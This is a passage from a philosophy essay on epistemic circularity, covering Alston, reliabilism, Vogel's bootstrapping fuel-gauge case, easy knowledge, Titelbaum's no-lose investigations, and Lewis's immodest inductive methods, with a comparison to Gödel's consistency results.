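Alston argues that track-record arguments can still justify their conclusions, provided that something like this principle is true: if it looks to me as though there is a tree in front of me, and I have no strong reason to think otherwise, I am justified in believing that there is one. I can then be justified in believing each premise of the argument without first establishing that perception is reliable, and I can become justified in believing the conclusion by inferring it from those premises.

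A critic might insist that I also need a justified belief that such experiences are a reliable guide. Alston replies that this demand never ends. If the experience is not enough without that belief, the same reasoning suggests that the two together are not enough without a justified belief that the combination is a reliable guide, and so on. At some point it must be enough that a condition holds, whether or not I have shown that it is a good one.

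A circular argument for the reliability of perception still cannot rationally persuade someone who rejects perception even in practice, because that person will not accept the premises, but it can help someone who relies on their senses all day and wonders whether there is any good reason to.

It also cannot provide what Alston calls full reflective justification, which requires us to show that a belief is justified, then that every premise we used is justified, and so on until no premise is left. To show that a perceptual belief is justified, we need a principle saying which perceptual beliefs are justified. Alston holds that such a principle is true only if beliefs of that kind are generally true, which is what we set out to prove. We can show that any particular belief is justified, but only by relying on something we have not yet shown to be justified. On this view, no belief is fully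 justified in the reflective sense, though many are justified.

### Being reliable and having shown it

Alston's defence relies on the difference between being justified in a belief and having shown that it is justified. This difference is central to reliabilism, which in its simplest form is the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to argue that it is.

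The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who suggested in a note published posthumously in 1931 that knowledge is true, certain belief obtained by a reliable process. David Armstrong later compared such knowledge to a thermometer reading. Suppose two people each read a thermometer in the same way and believe that it is 20 degrees outside. One thermometer works, and the other has been stuck at 20 for a month. According to simple reliabilism, the first person's belief is justified and the second person's is not, even if neither could tell the difference.

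Some philosophers dislike this result because the two people seem equally sensible. But the view explains how people can have justified beliefs without being able to defend them. Reid observed that children have to believe what adults tell them long before they can assess testimony, and that they would die if they waited. A reliabilist can say that these children have many justified beliefs as long as the adults are generally reliable.

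### Twenty readings of a fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes trouble for reliabilism. Roxanne reads the fuel gauge in her car and believes whatever it indicates. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. One morning she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the gauge agrees with the tank.

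She believes line 1 because she looked at the gauge, and line 2 because of what it read. She does the same on 20 mornings, with various readings, and finds that gauge and tank "agreed" every time. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

If reliabilism is true, it is hard to say where she went wrong. Her eyesight is reliable, so line 1 is justified, and the gauge is reliable, so line 2 is too. Line 3 follows from them, and 20 successes out of 20 would normally be good evidence, but she has never looked in the tank.

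Now suppose that the gauge is broken and its needle moves at random. Her records might look like this:

| Morning | Gauge reads | Roxanne believes the tank is | The tank is really | What she records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three-quarters | Three-quarters full | Full | Agreement |
| 2 | One-quarter | One-quarter full | Three-quarters full | Agreement |
| 3 | Half | Half full | Half full | Agreement |
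| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | Full | Full | One-quarter full | Agreement |

The tally is again 20 out of 20, because she compares the gauge with a belief she got from the gauge. If she had checked it against a dipstick instead, and the needle moved at random between five positions, she could have expected about four agreements.

A reliabilist can reply that the two cases differ because, with the broken gauge, line 2 is not justified, and so neither is her conclusion. Her procedure therefore never justifies a false belief that the gauge is reliable. But this helps her little, since she could not tell from her records which case she was in.

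Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem remains even without generalising from 20 cases. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can deduce from a single "agreement" that it is always right. This version relies only on closure, the principle that anything that follows from justified beliefs is also justified.

It does not help reliabilists either to add that a belief is not justified if the believer has evidence against the process behind it, because Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge. They cannot count her lack of evidence *for* it as a problem without giving up the main idea of reliabilism.

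### Easy knowledge

Views other than reliabilism also have this problem. In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen presented it as a dilemma about whether we must know that a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it.

Suppose we must know that a source of belief is reliable before we can learn anything from it. Then we cannot learn anything by perception until we know that perception is reliable. But we could learn that only from facts about the world, which we discover partly by perception. So we could never start learning by perception, and scepticism follows.

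Suppose instead that we don't need to know that a source is reliable before we can learn from it. Then we could use what we learn from the source to establish that it is reliable, as Roxanne does, and knowledge of reliability would be much too easy to get.

McBride (2017) discusses another of Cohen's examples of easy knowledge in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop might be a white table under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. If the first step lets him know that the table is red, the second seems to let him know that the lighting is not misleading. But a white table under red lights would have looked the same, so this reasoning would not reassure a sensible child.

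Alston's principle about perception falls on this second side of the dilemma, since it allows perceptual beliefs to be justified before we have any reason to think that perception is reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular arguments has worse consequences than Alston thought. Some philosophers have accepted the consequences and allowed that Roxanne's method can give her knowledge. Kallestrup (2012) argues in *Bootstrap and rollback* that these attempts are inadequate and that her reasoning suffers from a more general kind of circularity.

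David Barnett thinks it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On his view, Roxanne goes wrong at line 2, when she first believes the gauge about the tank, and philosophers have put the mistake in the wrong place. This fits our finding that someone who seriously distrusts a formal system should also distrust its unchecked theorems about ordinary sums. But if a source is questionable whenever we lack prior evidence for it, then perception is questionable too, and we return to the sceptical side of Cohen's dilemma.

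### A test that cannot be failed

Titelbaum gives a more exact account of what is wrong with Roxanne's investigation, which is that it can add support for her conclusion but cannot take any away. Before she takes any readings, she can work out that she will record an agreement every time. If the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing that it is, and if it is not, she will still find no evidence against it.

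Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. An investigation of a claim p is of this kind if, before it begins:

- the investigator is not justified in believing p;
- she knows that it will not leave her justified in believing that p is false;
- she knows that if p is true, it will leave her justified in believing p.

Titelbaum proposes that a correct theory of justification does not allow such investigations, except in some odd cases, such as those involving memory loss.

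To illustrate this, Titelbaum imagines a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has had many, and to invent convincing ones if he has not. The king knows that the jester will obey, because disobedience means death. The jester spends the evening telling true stories. It would be absurd if this justified the king in believing the rumour, since he knew beforehand that he would hear such stories whether or not it was true.

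Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis but doubted it, because the process by which I know that I am conscious can only give the answer "yes", yet seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation, because whenever I can investigate whether I am conscious, I am already justified in believing that I am. Roxanne, by contrast, begins with no justification for trusting her gauge.

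A theory of justification can rule out no-lose investigations in several ways. The drastic one is to say that nobody is ever justified in believing anything. Titelbaum describes three others:

- **Reject closure.** Roxanne may be justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", but not in believing what follows about the gauge.
- **Grant some trust for free.** Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to rely on basic sources such as perception without any evidence that they are reliable. We have this entitlement from the start, so no investigation can earn it. It does not extend to fuel gauges, which we have to check.
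- **Make lack of justification noticeable.** Suppose that whenever a belief of hers is unjustified, Roxanne is in a position to tell. If the gauge were broken, she could notice that her beliefs about the tank were unjustified and infer that something was wrong. Her investigation could then count against the gauge.

A reliabilist who accepts closure cannot easily use any of these. Simple reliabilism does not entitle anyone to trust a source by default, and it allows that people may not be able to tell whether their beliefs are justified. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or the idea that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to.

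### Circular support that could have failed

An epistemically circular argument can still fail. If I look at a bird to check your claim that it is a goldfinch, I may see a sparrow. We use perception to find out whether our predictions come true, and sometimes they do not. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and people have learned from such disagreements between the senses when not to trust their eyes. If the whole of perception were a jumble, we would expect far more conflicts than we find. Finding few is some evidence that it is not a jumble, even though we use perception to count them.

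*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that when a witness gives a large body of testimony, we may be able to judge his reliability from the testimony itself. But it is dogmatic to trust a witness only because he says he is reliable, and foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm that crystal balls are reliable.

Suppose a man whose honesty is in doubt describes a whole day in detail, and a lawyer then asks him about the same events in a different order. A careless liar will probably contradict himself about where he had lunch or who was driving, so if the man hasn't done so after several hours, we have some evidence that he is honest. Reid was right that we cannot settle whether a man is honest by asking him whether he is, but we can learn a good deal by asking him about other things. However, a well-prepared liar can also avoid contradicting himself. Agreement among a source's outputs is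 good evidence against random error but much weaker evidence against systematic deception, since Descartes's malignant being could supply a lifetime of consistent illusions.

Michael Bergmann instead distinguishes benign from malignant circularity by whether the person doubts the source to begin with. If I am seriously unsure whether my memory is reliable, I cannot remove the doubt by remembering occasions when it was right, and the circularity is malignant. If I have no such doubt, I may come to believe that my memory is reliable partly by using it, and the circularity alone does not make my belief unjustified. The distinction explains why an epistemically circular argument never satisfies a doubter. It explains less well what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, because her 20 agreements would be worthless even if she had never doubted the gauge.

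Yudkowsky defends circular justification more broadly in the essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. We believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. If someone asks why the future should resemble the past, we can appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. But we seem to trust Occam's razor because it has worked in the past. Yudkowsky answers that we have to examine our ways of thinking with the mind we have, because we have no other. We should still question induction and Occam's razor as hard as we can, using everything we know, including induction and Occam's razor.

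That seems right as advice, but the essay also describes creatures who show how little such self-examination can guarantee. They expect that the more often something has happened, the *less* likely it is to happen again. Their predictions nearly always fail. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that has never worked, they reply that it is bound to work next time because it has never worked before.

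This case is harder than Roxanne's because their rule could fail its test. If it had always worked, they would conclude from it that it was about to stop working. Our rule could fail too, since if induction had usually failed, we would conclude by induction that we should stop trusting it. Both rules happen to pass in a world like ours. So a test that someone could fail may still be worthless if they use a bad rule to interpret the result. Yudkowsky can say that our rule is better than theirs, and we have every reason to agree, but all those reasons depend on our rule.

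### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis studied this kind of self-support in precise terms. An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic way of deciding how strongly to believe something on given evidence. We would like to use the most accurate method, but we need an inductive method to estimate which one is most accurate. Lewis compares this to choosing a consumer magazine when every magazine publishes rankings of consumer magazines. We could not use the rankings unless we already knew whose to believe.

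Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method. In an example Lewis borrows from Stephen Barker, a crystal-gazer says her method is reliable because she checked in the crystal ball and the answer was "Yes".

But a method that is *not* immodest has a serious fault, because by its own estimate some other method is more accurate. Anyone who trusts it and wants to be accurate should therefore switch to that other method. If the new method also rates another as more accurate, they should switch again, and so on. They can settle only on an immodest method, so Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient for a method to deserve it.

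How much this requirement rules out depends on how we measure accuracy. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that we have seen a sample of s things, n of them red. Carnap's methods give the next thing this probability of being red:

(n + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ measures caution. It works as though we had added λ imaginary things to the sample, divided equally among the kinds. Suppose there are two kinds and we have seen one thing, which was red. With λ = 20 the probability that the next thing is red is about 0.52, with λ = 2 it is about 0.67, and with λ = 0 it is 1.

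Using a measure of accuracy that Carnap had suggested, Lewis calculated that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample, which would have given a way to choose among them. But when everything in the sample is of the same kind, or the sample is empty, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0. After a single red thing, this method assigns probability 1 to the next being red. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and blamed the measure of accuracy. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) continues a dispute about the calculation. Spielman had argued that Lewis set up the equations wrongly, and that every admissible method in the family is immodest once they are corrected.

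With a different and very common measure, it is easy to see why immodesty comes cheaply. Suppose a method gives rain a probability of p, and we score a forecast r by a penalty of (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it does not. By the method's own lights, the expected penalty for forecasting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The last term is smallest when r equals p. If the method gives rain a probability of 0.7, the expected penalty, calculated from that probability, is 0.21 for its own forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of either 0.5 or 0.9. If a method gives rain a probability of 0.1, its own forecast likewise has the lowest expected penalty by its own calculation. On this measure, the same is true of every method that obeys the laws of probability, so we learn nothing about the weather from finding that it is true of a particular method.

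Immodesty is a fairly weak kind of self-approval, because a method can estimate both that it is the best available and that it will often be wrong. A related limit, discussed earlier, is that a coherent person who knows her own opinions cannot be very confident that she is an anti-expert. Coherence forces her to take a fairly favourable view of her present opinions, so that view is poor evidence that they are right.

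### How this compares with formal systems

Roxanne's tally has the same basic defect as a formal system's proof of its own consistency: it is certain to appear if something is wrong. The difference is in what happens when nothing is wrong:

| Source | What happens if it is sound or reliable | What happens if it is inconsistent or unreliable | What a favourable result tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne's gauge | 20 agreements out of 20 | 20 agreements out of 20 | Nothing |
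| A man asked whether he is honest | He says that he is | He usually says that he is | Almost nothing |
| A system that meets Gödel's conditions | It has no proof of Con(T) | If it is inconsistent, it has a proof of Con(T) | That it is inconsistent |

An honest man can say that he is honest, and his saying so doesn't show that he is a liar. But if a system T that meets Gödel's conditions proves Con(T), it is inconsistent. Reid's remark therefore explains why such a proof would not reassure us, but not why a consistent system lacks one. Explaining that requires the derivability conditions, which have no counterpart in a man answering a question or a driver reading a gauge.

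Lewis's requirement does not clearly count against PA, even though PA cannot prove that it is consistent. The methods that Lewis rejects estimate that a rival is better, whereas PA, if it is sound, proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. PA + ¬Con(PA) is more like those methods, because it proves that it is inconsistent, so anyone who believed all its theorems would have to believe that they should not trust it.

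Formal systems also have an advantage over our basic faculties. Someone who doubts PA can turn to Gentzen's argument, which uses a principle that PA does not prove, much as Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. If we doubt perception, memory and reasoning all at once, we have no independent check, since we would need at least one of them to follow any argument in their favour. Reid concluded that we have to trust our faculties until God gives us new ones with which to judge the old ones.
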